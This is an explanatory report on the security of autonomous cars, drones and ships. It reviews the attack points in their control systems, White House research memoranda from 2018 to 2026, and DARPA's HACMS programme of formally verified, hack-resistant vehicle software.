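# Security of autonomous cars, drones and ships as a US federal research priority

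## How autonomous vehicles work and how they can fail or be attacked

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck, aircraft or vessel that senses its surroundings and steers itself without a human for at least part of a trip. Robotaxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, drones inspect bridges and pipelines, and navies and shipping companies are testing vessels with few or no people aboard. Since 2018, the White House has issued memoranda telling federal agencies to fund research that makes such vehicles easier to deploy, and since 2019 these memoranda have covered land, air and sea vehicles together. In the 2020 memorandum, the White House also asked for technology to help regulators check safety and security quickly.

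Security means protection against people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The need for it grows with the number of autonomous vehicles in use. MITRE, which runs federally funded research centres, pointed out in *Autonomous Systems and Counter-Autonomy* (2024), a memo for the incoming administration, that wider use of autonomous systems also increases their attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can feed data or commands into a system.

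### One pass through the control cycle

A robotaxi coming up behind a cyclist on a city street first has to sense what is ahead. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) each register something, and software merges their readings, a step called sensor fusion. *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment*, a briefing for Congress (Canis, 2021), divides sensing into detecting an object and then classifying it, since a plastic bag in the wind calls for a different response from a bicycle.

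The car also has to determine its position precisely enough to know which lane it is in. Satellite navigation, such as the American GPS, gives an approximate position, and the software refines it by comparing sensor data with a detailed stored map. To predict where the cyclist will go, the software links successive sightings into a track and extrapolates it a few seconds ahead. It then chooses a path and a speed, perhaps staying behind the cyclist until the oncoming lane is clear, and turns that plan into steering and braking. The process then repeats because the cyclist has moved.

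*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, describes the same basic architecture in cars, ground robots and drones. It excludes designs in which a single network is trained to do most of these steps at once, an approach some developers use. The weight of each step differs between vehicles. Much of a drone's control work goes into keeping it upright. Its inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and the innermost control loop of PX4, an open-source autopilot, corrects the drone's balance about 400 times a second, while an outer loop steers it along its route at 100 to 250 times a second. A false inertial reading can therefore destabilize a drone within milliseconds. Drones mostly do without the elaborate prediction of other road users that a car needs. They plan a path to a known goal and adjust it when an obstacle appears.

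That survey does not cover ships, but the same five steps apply to them at a much slower pace. Ships rely mainly on radar and cameras, along with the identity and position reports that other vessels broadcast by radio. A loaded cargo ship needs a long distance to stop or turn, so its software has to predict other ships' movements minutes ahead and commit to a manoeuvre early. A bad reading may do no damage for some time, which gives people a chance to notice it, but the ship may already be badly placed by the time they do.

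### Levels of automation and the safe stop

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation for road vehicles, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the car drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no one ready to take over while it is within its operating domain (the roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for), and a Level 5 car has no such limits.

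The change from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for security because a Level 4 vehicle must handle its own failures. When it cannot continue, it comes to a safe stop, which SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition" and defines for cars as stable and stopped. In one example from SAE's standard, a driverless car with a fault turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. But a car that stops in its lane also meets the definition.

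A car can often make some kind of safe stop after losing much of its sensing, but a drone or ship may need the equipment that has just failed. A multirotor drone that cuts its motors will drop, so to stop safely it has to hover while the battery lasts or land, and landing requires a clear patch of ground and a good estimate of where that patch is. A ship with its engines off drifts with the wind and current. To hold position it needs propulsion and usually a reliable position fix, unless the water is shallow enough to anchor.

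An attacker's goal may also be to trigger the safe stop. Triggering it in a few hundred cars could block a large part of a city, even if the attacker cannot take control of any of them.

### Where trouble enters the cycle

Faults and attacks enter the cycle at five points: sensors, positioning signals, communications and cloud services, the supply chain, and human supervisors.

The two main attacks on sensors are spoofing, which feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, and jamming, which drowns out a signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. Neither guarantees harm. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a lidar register a car that does not exist. This phantom must appear very close to trigger an emergency stop directly, but creating one within five metres of a modern lidar is difficult, and the cameras may contradict it. A phantom somewhat farther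 away is easier to produce. If it moves consistently from frame to frame, the tracking software will follow it, the prediction software may extrapolate it into the robotaxi's path, and the planner will then brake hard. Because the later steps of the cycle sometimes filter out a false reading and sometimes magnify it, a successful laboratory attack on one sensor shows little about how the whole vehicle would respond.

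Positioning signals come from outside the vehicle. Because they are faint by the time they reach the ground, they are easy to jam and possible to imitate. A vehicle that receives a false position may sense everything around it correctly and still head for the wrong place. A car can check its position against lane markings and its stored map, but a drone over farmland or a ship out of sight of land has much less to check against.

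Attackers can get into a vehicle through its communications. According to Canis, even a conventional car has more than a dozen possible entry points, including the airbag, the lighting system and the tyre pressure monitor. Autonomous vehicles add links to each other, to roadside equipment and to the manufacturer. Intruders can exploit the manufacturer's remote software updates, but these updates are also the fastest way to repair a weakness once it is found. Cloud services (the remote computers that dispatch vehicles or send them maps) can cause trouble even without an attacker. If vehicles need an answer from a server to proceed and the server is down, they all stop.

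A vehicle can also leave the factory with vulnerabilities in the parts its manufacturer bought, which include sensors, chips, radio modules and a great deal of software. Amorim, Schneider and colleagues note in an article on certifying such systems that the designs of off-the-shelf components are usually public, and that an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it wherever that component is used. MITRE also raises concerns about dependence on raw materials and manufacturing under foreign control. A supplier, or a government with power over it, could in principle plant a flaw on purpose.

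Driverless cars still call on people for remote assistance, in which someone at a distance advises or directs a vehicle when its software is unsure. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops before an object too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The software still does all the driving, whereas in remote driving a person at a distance steers and brakes in real time. Remote supervisors have more authority at sea. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. It allows a ship's master to sit in a control centre on shore and remain responsible for the vessel, according to da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous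 ships* (2026) reports that remote crew should also be able to intervene or override the ship's systems.

An override is a good safety measure, but an intruder would also want control of it. A supervisor can make a mistake, act on a doctored video feed, or lose the connection when they need to intervene.

### Safety, security and reliability

The differences between reliability, safety and security matter more for autonomous vehicles than for most machines, though people often use the words interchangeably. Reliability is how consistently a system does its job when nobody is attacking it. Safety means keeping harm to people acceptably low, and safety engineers have traditionally focused on accidents. Security concerns deliberate interference. A robotaxi that pulls over whenever it rains is unreliable but may be quite safe. One that has driven ten million miles without failing is reliable,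 but it could still be insecure if anyone who learns a certain password can control it.

Safety and security mostly support each other, since a car that an intruder can steer is not safe, but they can also conflict. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes an incident in San Francisco in January 2026 involving a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. A man stepped in front of the car, which was carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. A taxi driver would have driven off, but the Waymo stayed put because its designers had made it stop whenever a person is close by. That rule protects pedestrians, but anyone who knows about it can use it to trap passengers. There is no obvious fix, because a car that will push past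 an attacker might also push past someone who is merely confused.

Safety and security engineers also disagree about how to handle changes to a system. Menon and Vidalis point out in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that safety engineers have to revalidate a critical system after each change, as thoroughly as its importance demands, while security engineers want to install patches continually as threats emerge. If a regulator takes a year to approve a version of the software, its owners should have patched it several times by then. This seems to me the most practical reason to want faster checks.

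### What a clean accident record measures

Companies seeking permission to operate usually cite the miles their vehicles have driven without serious harm. This record is evidence of safety, and statisticians can estimate how strong that evidence is.

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a given kind of serious event. Let r be the true chance of such an event in any one mile, and assume the miles are independent. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn) for small r. Setting this chance to 5% gives rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/n. For 300 million miles, the bound is about one event per 100 million miles. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

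*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, used the same reasoning to calculate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show that they match human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only put an upper limit on it, the same fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Robotaxi fleets are now far larger than 100 cars, so 275 million miles now looks more realistic.

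Even without attackers, the assumption that miles driven are independent is doubtful. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that driving data can cluster by route and weather, software updates change the system partway through data collection, and failures may be correlated. A hundred million miles driven in sunny Phoenix, for example, are little evidence of how a car will handle sleet. Analysts can allow for some of this, such as by collecting data in more places or giving less weight to data from old versions of the software.

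This calculation doesn't work when there is an adversary, and driving more miles doesn't fix it. The chance that an attack does harm in a given mile is the chance that somebody attacks multiplied by the chance that the attack works. A clean record limits only the product. If nobody attacked during those 300 million miles, the record would be the same even if every attack would have worked. Menon and Vidalis observe that the likelihood of an attack changes with public knowledge of a weakness and the availability of a patch, and that it rises with the potential damage, because greater stakes motivate attackers. Ordinary risk estimates treat likelihood and consequence as separate numbers. Menon and Vidalis add that a breach can persist without visible signs, so some of the clean miles may have been driven by vehicles that were already compromised.

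A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or attack disables many vehicles, or supposedly independent parts, at once. A fleet of 3,000 identical robotaxis that each drive 200 miles a day would complete 300 million miles in 500 days. If the record is clean, the 3/n bound allows at most one serious event per 100 million miles, or about one every 167 days across the fleet. But if someone exploits a shared software flaw on day 501 and every car crashes, the average over the whole period rises to about one event per 100,000 miles, a thousand times the bound. The bound fails here because it treats the miles as independent trials, when all 3,000 cars were running the same software under conditions in which the flaw did not matter.

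Backup equipment also protects less well against attacks than against random failures. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it once in a million. That figure no longer applies if an attacker blinds both together. Using parts from different makers makes a single flaw less likely to affect all of them, but Menon and Vidalis warn that each extra supplier adds points of vulnerability.

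The usual alternative to judging safety by miles driven is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines acceptable safety as meeting every safety constraint, as shown by such a case, rather than as a low total of expected harm. Under that definition, a vehicle that anyone can hijack is unacceptable even if its average safety record is good, as long as the listed constraints rule out hijacking. The case must also cover what the vehicle does when conditions exceed its limits, which an attack can cause. Safety engineers already expect to revise the case whenever the vehicle changes, but to cover security they would also have to revise it when attackers learn something new, even if the vehicle has not changed.

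## White House research memoranda on autonomous vehicles, 2018–2026

Each year the White House sends federal agencies a memorandum on which research to favour. The 2018 memorandum included a few sentences on autonomous vehicles, and the 2020 one included a detailed list of tasks. The subject then disappeared for several years and returned in 2025 as a branch of artificial intelligence.

### What a priorities memorandum does

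The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on research, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) write the R&D priorities memorandum, usually between July and September. Agencies use the memorandum to prepare their budget submissions to OMB, according to the Computing Research Association's *Biden Administration Releases R&D Priorities Memo* (2021). OMB combines these submissions into the president's annual budget request, due to Congress in early February, and Congress decides how much each agency gets.

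The memorandum appropriates no money. McKenzie and Zhang (2025) wrote in *FYI science policy briefs* that the 2025 edition would not directly influence federal spending. Any effect comes earlier, when an agency's staff choose between projects. For example, Young and Prabhakar (2023), in *Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2025 Budget*, told agencies to attach an addendum explaining how each requested amount served the priorities, and to stay within the spending levels that OMB gave them. An official at the Department of Transportation who wanted to study attacks on lidar could point to a matching priority, but would still have to take the money from something else.

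The process is also slow. A memorandum signed in July 2018 guided budget requests for fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019. A project funded that year might have reported results in 2022, by which time the vehicles and the attacks on them would have changed.

### 2018 to 2020: a lengthening list of tasks

In *FY 2020 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Mulvaney and Kratsios (2018) placed self-driving cars and drones in a section on connectivity, alongside 5G wireless networks, reasoning that such vehicles rely heavily on robust and secure connections. They asked agencies to prioritize research that would lower barriers to deploying autonomous vehicles, and to develop operating standards and a traffic management system for drones. They did not mention autonomous ships.

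Some barriers to deployment are technical, such as a drone's inability to detect other aircraft, and others are rules written for vehicles with drivers. Research can close technical gaps, but it can only give regulators grounds for changing a rule. Mulvaney and Kratsios wanted to address both kinds of barrier by pairing federal research with "targeted deregulation".

When Mulvaney and Kratsios discussed security in their 2018 memorandum, they mostly treated autonomous systems as military technology or as a threat. They listed them among the technologies that the armed forces needed, and asked for research to protect the country's infrastructure from "emerging threats from autonomous systems". They also wanted secure communications networks, but they did not ask specifically for research into whether someone could deceive a car's sensors or take over its software.

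A year later, Vought and Droegemeier (2019) extended the request to "surface, air, and marine autonomous vehicles" in *Fiscal Year 2021 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*. They asked for operating standards, ways of integrating the vehicles with existing traffic, traffic management systems and "defense/security operations". They did not explain the last phrase, which could mean using autonomous vehicles for defence, stopping hostile ones, or protecting friendly ones from attack. An agency could have used it to justify quite different projects.

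Naming the three domains together made technical sense because ships, drones and cars all use the same satellite signals, and a better way of detecting false signals could help all three. But the federal government regulates them separately, so a research project that serves all three regulators is not an obvious priority for any of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes safety standards for cars, the Federal Aviation Administration controls the airspace, and the Coast Guard oversees shipping.

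In January 2020 the Department of Transportation and the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates research across agencies, published a policy document, *Automated Vehicles 4.0*, to map federal work on automated road vehicles. It covered 38 federal departments, agencies, commissions and White House offices and set out ten principles. One was to emphasize security and cybersecurity, and others included modernizing regulations and staying neutral between technologies. The document imposed no requirements on manufacturers and provided no money.

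Vought and Droegemeier (2020) made the most specific request that August, in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*. They gave "Autonomous and Remotely Piloted Vehicles" its own heading, kept the three domains and the aim of lowering barriers, and added several tasks to the 2019 list. Each addition addresses a practical problem, and most also create a security problem.

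Sense-and-avoid technology takes over the pilot's job of watching for other traffic and steering clear of it. It uses the vehicle's own sensors, position reports broadcast by other craft, or both. If a vehicle relies on those broadcasts, someone who transmits a false one may be able to make it swerve. The remedy is to check the reports against a camera or radar, but this adds weight and cost, which are both tightly limited on a small drone.

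Vought and Droegemeier also asked for technology to help the police deal with autonomous and remotely piloted vehicles. Officers cannot signal a drone to pull over or ask an empty car for a licence. A command that lets the police stop a vehicle remotely would solve this, but it would also give attackers a new entry point to every vehicle that accepts it. Anyone who stole the credentials could halt a fleet. Traffic management raises a similar concern because many vehicles would depend on it too.

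The last addition was technology to help regulators with "quickly and effectively validating the safety and security" of advanced transport. This addresses the problem of rechecking a vehicle after every software update. A regulator might, for example, use a simulator that runs a standard set of attacks against each new version, or a program that identifies which parts of a safety case an update has affected. Those examples are only illustrations. Vought and Droegemeier gave none, and they did not assign the task to a particular agency or set a measure of success.

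Speed and effectiveness can also conflict. A tool that finds more flaws per hour improves both, but an agency under pressure to approve vehicles could more easily gain speed by checking less. The 2020 memorandum sets no minimum standard of evidence that would prevent this.

In the same memorandum, Vought and Droegemeier also asked for research on secure and trustworthy AI, for testbeds, and for ways to measure an AI system's robustness. An ambitious agency could have combined these with the vehicle tasks, but it would have had little time. The Trump administration left office in January 2021, before the fiscal 2022 request was due in Congress, and its successor had other priorities.

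### 2021 to 2024: vehicles drop out

The Biden administration's first memorandum, in August 2021, focused on pandemics, climate change, social equity and domestic manufacturing. *White House Sets R&D Priorities Across Agencies* (2021), from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, lists the memorandum's eight critical technologies, including AI, quantum science, computing, biotechnology, robotics and space. Robotics is the entry closest to autonomous vehicles.

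Young and Nelson (2022), in *Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2024 Budget*, added several technologies, including undersea ones, but again no autonomous vehicles. They discussed transport mostly under climate, in connection with cleaner aviation, shipping and freight. Their section on catastrophic risks was more relevant to vehicle security than their technology list, because there they asked for research on authentication, software security, intrusion detection and the "security and resilience of embedded systems". Embedded systems are computers built into machines, such as the units that control a car's brakes, so a proposal to protect those units would have fitted the priority well.

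In 2023 Young and Prabhakar issued a four-page memorandum, less than half the length of its predecessor, as Taylor (2023) noted in *White House Sets Research Priorities for Fiscal Year 2025*. In its one item on autonomous systems, they asked agencies to address the effects of these systems on national security. They also asked for "building in security by design" and named traffic safety as a field that had not traditionally benefited from research.

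Young and Prabhakar made a request in their memorandum similar to the 2020 request for regulators' tools. They wanted tools and methods to guide the design of regulation against threats from AI, including threats to safety and security. These would help officials decide what rules to write, but officials need other things, such as test equipment and access to the software, to decide whether a particular robotaxi satisfies an existing rule.

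The White House may not have issued an R&D priorities memorandum in 2024. Its list of OMB memoranda shows no such memorandum between July 2024 and mid-January 2025, a period that includes the usual publication season. Young and Coker (2024) sent agencies a separate letter about cybersecurity spending in July 2024, titled *Administration Cybersecurity Priorities for the FY 2026 Budget*.

Throughout these years the White House asked for secure software and trustworthy AI, but it stopped asking for research to bring autonomous vehicles into use and help regulators approve them. This did not necessarily stop any work, because agencies have their own missions and Congress can fund programmes that are not in any memorandum. But researchers proposing to test how well robotaxis withstand attacks had less in the memoranda to cite in support.

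### 2025 and 2026: from vehicles to robots

Vehicles returned to the White House's research priorities on 23 September 2025, in the second Trump administration's first list, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025). Both men had signed earlier memoranda, but they now treated vehicles differently. The memorandum lists drones and self-driving cars, along with autonomous robotics and advanced sensors, as examples of "embodied AI", meaning AI that acts on the physical world through a machine. It does not name ships, but a separate passage on military capabilities covers unmanned and autonomous systems in general.

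The same paragraph on AI covers two subjects that matter for vehicle security. One is adversarial robustness, an AI system's ability to keep working correctly when someone feeds it inputs designed to fool it. The other is better methods of evaluating AI for reliability, accuracy and robustness. Regulators could use such methods, although Vought and Kratsios did not mention regulators when discussing them.

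Classifying a car as AI directs attention to some of its weaknesses and away from others. Research on adversarial robustness may well help a camera system that misreads an altered road sign, but it does little about a forged satellite signal, a compromised update server or a dispatch system that fails and strands the whole fleet. A laboratory could also make an image classifier more robust without testing it in a whole vehicle.

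In July 2026 the White House's research priorities moved further from autonomous vehicles. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) set six national missions: AI, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors. The memorandum was an annex to a longer report on American science, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026).

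In the robotics mission, Kratsios and Vought called for "general-purpose autonomous systems" that can handle objects, move around and operate reliably in real-world environments. The stated aims were scientific discovery and American reindustrialization, which suit factory or laboratory robots better than robotaxis. They did not mention cars, drones or ships, and they discussed reliability without mentioning attackers. Some of the basic research they favoured could still help secure autonomous vehicles, including work on cryptography, the control of complex systems, and the physics behind precise positioning and timing.

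A month later, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) again covered land, air and sea together. Congress requires OSTP to submit such a strategy after each National Security Strategy. An appendix lists technologies that are or may become critical to national security, and its section on AI includes "Autonomous systems for surface, air, maritime, space, and cyber domains". The section also has entries for sensor fusion, for adversarial robustness and AI security, and for identifying and authenticating autonomous agents.

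Other parts of the appendix cover the detection of interference, jamming and spoofing; navigation technology that resists disruption; and the security of computing supply chains and of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery. Together, these entries cover attacks through sensors, positioning signals, communications and suppliers, a wider range than in any of the memoranda. The appendix has no entry for the people who supervise vehicles remotely.

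The strategy also recommends duplicating a critical function "across systems that do not share the same vulnerabilities", so that an adversary has to solve several hard problems at once. Its example is the nuclear deterrent, which is split between submarines, missiles and bombers. For a ship or drone, the equivalent would be to back up satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which need no outside signal, because a second satellite receiver would probably fail under the same jamming.

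However, the strategy is limited as a plan for civilian vehicles. It concerns military advantage and homeland defence, and describes its list as covering only some of the technologies relevant to national security. It provides no money, and leaves detailed plans for each technology to OSTP and the National Security Council. It calls for eliminating excessive rules that keep industry from contributing to national security, but does not repeat the 2020 request for tools to help regulators. To deal with foreign suppliers, it relies mainly on legal powers, including the import restrictions that now cover some vehicle technology.

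### Following the money

The federal budget has no line for the security of autonomous vehicles. The work is part of larger programmes at several agencies, which also cover research on traffic, aircraft, robotics and computing. Agencies send OMB addenda explaining how they serve the White House's priorities, while the public gets a summary in *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume of the budget. The summary shows which agencies gain or lose funding, but not how much any of them spends on, say, protecting a drone from false signals.

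Transport is one example of how loosely funding follows the memoranda. In the years when the White House had dropped autonomous vehicles from its priorities, it also backed ARPA-I, a new research agency within the Department of Transportation. Its fiscal 2023 budget described ARPA-I as a way to achieve the infrastructure law's goals faster. Such an agency can fund vehicle security, but its existence does not show that it did.

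In its fiscal 2027 request for civilian science, the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 54% and NASA's science directorate by 47%, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). The NSF cut matters more here because the foundation pays for much of the university research in computer science and robotics. NASA does its research on drones and air traffic in a separate aeronautics directorate, so the 47% figure is a poor guide to funding for that work.

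The proposed NSF cut is also in tension with the July 2026 memorandum, in which Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to devote a larger share of their research budgets to foundational work. Kratsios was due to testify on the 2027 request the day after he signed the memorandum, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's charter for the hearing. The request and the memorandum cover different fiscal years, and an agency could devote a larger share of a smaller budget to foundational research while spending less on it. For example, if an agency spends half of its $100 million budget on foundational research and then loses 54% of that budget, it can spend at most $46 million on such research, down from $50 million.

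Congress need not follow the White House's priorities because it ultimately sets research budgets, as McKenzie (2025) notes in *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027*. FYI, McKenzie's news service, has since reported that Senate appropriators, unlike the House, proposed modest increases for NSF and NASA science ahead of a funding deadline on 11 December 2026. Delays can hurt laboratories even when the final budget is generous. In April 2026, APS News found that NSF was making particularly few new awards and competitive renewals compared with previous years.

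Military spending is much larger. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy. According to the breakdown officials gave reporters in June 2025, about $9.4 billion of this was for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater craft, $210 million for ground vehicles, and $1.2 billion for software and for making the different systems work together. Aircraft accounted for about 70% of the total and ground vehicles for less than 2%. Ground vehicles are more prominent in civilian deployment, where robotaxis are among the most visible products.

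That $13.4 billion combines development with procurement, the purchase of finished equipment, so it is not a research budget. When the Navy buys a drone boat, the contractor may spend some of the money on protecting it, but outsiders don't necessarily learn how the protection works or how well it performed in tests. A research grant of a few million dollars can do more for civilian regulators if it produces a published test method.

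Even development work transfers unevenly from military to civilian drones. Military drones have to operate while an enemy jams them, so their makers have a strong reason to work on navigation without satellites. Some of that knowledge reaches civilian products, but some remains classified, and some relies on sensors that cost more than an entire delivery drone.

### Public money or private

The July 2026 memorandum contains arguments both for spending public money on this research and for leaving it to industry. Kratsios and Vought wrote that the government has an advantage over companies in work whose payoffs are distant, widely shared and hard to capture privately. Much of the research on vehicle security fits this description. If a company publishes a good way to detect false lidar returns, its competitors can use it for free, and if it keeps the method secret, other companies' vehicles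 stay exposed. Companies will therefore tend to spend less on such work than it is worth to the public.

A company also suffers only part of the harm from an attack. If someone halts a thousand robotaxis at rush hour, the operator loses fares and some reputation, but the stopped cars delay other drivers for hours and may block an ambulance. An operator that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such attacks. Regulation or legal liability could correct the incentive without public research, but a regulator would still need a way to tell whether the company had done enough.

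On the other hand, the companies have the vehicles, the driving data and most of the engineers. A university group may be working with a sensor two generations old and software that no robotaxi runs. Companies can also fix a flaw within days, while research guided by the memoranda takes years. Public money may also pay for work that a company would have done anyway. Kratsios and Vought wrote that federal research in general works best when it draws in private investment rather than replacing it, and noted that industry's share of research funding had doubled over the past half century.

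In their memorandum, Kratsios and Vought wrote that an agency proposing to expand later-stage development significantly should justify why the work would not happen without federal support. This applies only to significant expansions, so existing projects can continue without such a justification. In an adjacent passage on the national missions, which include robotics, they supported federal research at every stage up to demonstration.

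The test gives different results for different tasks on the 2020 list. A delivery company cannot fly its drones routinely unless they avoid other aircraft, so it has a strong reason to pay for sense-and-avoid equipment itself. Tools for regulators, by contrast, have few customers besides governments, and a manufacturer that supplied the tool for judging its own vehicle would have a conflict of interest. An agency should therefore find it easy to argue that industry will not build these tools unprompted.

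But such tools come late in the research process. Somebody has to try them on real vehicles, compare the results with known flaws and adapt the tools as the software changes, and this work looks like development. An agency trying to raise its share of foundational research therefore has a reason to avoid them, even if they pass the test. Kratsios and Vought did leave other options, including shared testing facilities, partnerships in which industry pays part of the cost, and prizes that attract at least three private dollars for each federal one. They suggested faster regulatory treatment as one possible reward for prize winners, but that would be a poor reward for an autonomous vehicle unless the regulator already had a quick and reliable way to check it.

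The August 2026 strategy divides public and private work in a similar way. It favours partnerships with industry for early and middle stages of development, and in most cases directs agencies to rely even more on the private sector for later stages. The White House suggests that this might apply to advanced sensing and navigation. For example, the government might fund the physics research behind a better miniature clock, while companies build the receiver that uses the clock to detect false satellite signals. This can work well if buyers want the receiver. But a drone maker competing on price may choose a cheaper one because its customers cannot easily see the difference, in which case the research does not reach the vehicles it was meant to protect.

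Public funding has worked best when the research was too uncertain for manufacturers to attempt and the results could be published. The usual example in this field is the verified software that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded in the 2010s, before the White House made any of these requests.

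## The DARPA programme that built hack-resistant drones and vehicles

DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017 to find out whether formal verification could keep attackers out of real vehicles. Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by computer, that software meets its specification. University researchers had recently taken control of an ordinary production car remotely, and manufacturers mostly patched security flaws after someone found them. HACMS researchers tried instead to rule out whole classes of flaw in advance. The HACMS researchers concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can use these on many vehicles at once, according to *The HACMS program* (2017) by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, all of whom had managed the programme.

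### The vehicles and the attacks

An air team and a ground team each worked on two vehicles, a research model that everyone in the programme could inspect and a restricted or military one. The air team had a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. The ground team had an Army robot and a self-driving version of the Heavy Equipment Transporter, an Army truck. The air team's project cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that supplied the project's operating systems.

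DARPA had professional attackers test the vehicles at the start of the programme and after each of its three 18-month phases. In the first round, the attackers had six weeks and full access to the vehicles, documentation and source code, and they found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and took over the controls. They compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory problems involving third-party components, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). They could then have crashed it or flown it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018).

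The air team then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to *HACMS*, DARPA's own case study. The attackers spent another six weeks attacking the new version, again with access to the source code, but could not break in by radio.

DARPA made the next round harder for the defenders by giving the attackers administrator rights inside one partition on each of the two aircraft. This partition ran the camera software on ordinary Linux, and the air team had deliberately left that software unverified. The attackers destroyed the camera software during a quadcopter flight, but after six weeks they had not escaped the partition or disrupted the flight of either aircraft.

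In the best-known test, in February 2017, the helicopter flew under attack with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA says the attack team tried and failed to hack the aircraft in mid-air. The air team's final report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), describes a more limited test, which included two attacks planned in advance. The attack team supplied a malicious USB device disguised as maintenance equipment, and Boeing itself rigged the camera software to imitate a part that a supplier had tampered with. The flight showed that the defences worked on a real aircraft, but the six-week trials are better evidence of how hard those defences are to beat.

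Those trials are also better evidence of security than a record of incident-free miles, because someone was certainly attacking the system. As with any such test, though, a different team, or the same team with a year, might have found a vulnerability. DARPA adds that nobody has hacked the system since, including in a public challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference. I give this less weight, since few people have a motive to attack a research aircraft, or access to one.

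### How the rebuilt software works

The air team put four obstacles in the way of an attacker who has taken over the quadcopter's camera software and wants to send a command to its motors.

The designers began with an architecture model, a formal description of every software component and every channel between components. In this model the camera software has one channel, through which it can send only the outlines of objects it has detected, and it has no channel to the motors. The designers also attached a contract to each component, stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A tool called AGREE tries to prove that the whole system's guarantee follows from the contracts of its parts. If it cannot, it produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the guarantee. The team used AGREE on the helicopter to check that a ground station with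 authority over only the camera could not steer the aircraft.

Researchers in the programme wrote the critical components in Ivory, a programming language that the software company Galois designed for the project. Many break-ins start with a memory error. For example, a program may write past the end of the space set aside for a message and overwrite its own instructions. Ivory leaves out the features that make such errors possible, and its compiler translates programs into C code free of memory errors. This matters most in parsers, which convert incoming bytes into data a program can use, because they handle whatever an outsider chooses to send. DARPA attributes a significant fraction of successful attacks to buggy parsers.

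The components run on seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a channel only if it holds a "capability", a token that names the object and the permitted actions. The kernel keeps these tokens, so programs cannot forge them. The camera software has no capability for the memory that holds the encryption keys. Administrator rights inside Linux do not change that, because Linux runs as an ordinary program on seL4.

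Finally, a build tool uses the architecture model to generate the kernel's initial set of capabilities and the code that connects the components. This keeps the finished software close to the model that the team analysed. Without the tool, a programmer could invalidate the analysis by adding a shortcut between two components.

In an April 2017 demonstration, attackers who had taken over the camera software on an insecure version of the quadcopter replaced the encryption keys and flew the drone away. On the secure version, they found only blank memory. They then overloaded the Linux partition until it crashed, which also cut off their own access. The operator restarted the partition over the secure radio link within seconds, while the drone kept flying.

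Boeing could not start from scratch with the helicopter, whose mission computer ran 87,000 lines of existing code. Its engineers first put all of it into one partition on top of seL4. This step alone added no security. They then split the software into several partitions and rewrote the parts that handled flight commands, while the camera and the data recorder stayed on Linux. The safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. Boeing's engineers did most of this work, so the method did not depend entirely on its inventors.

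The ground team also put seL4 on both of its vehicles. It concentrated on tools with which non-specialists could combine verified and unverified software.

### What the proofs cover

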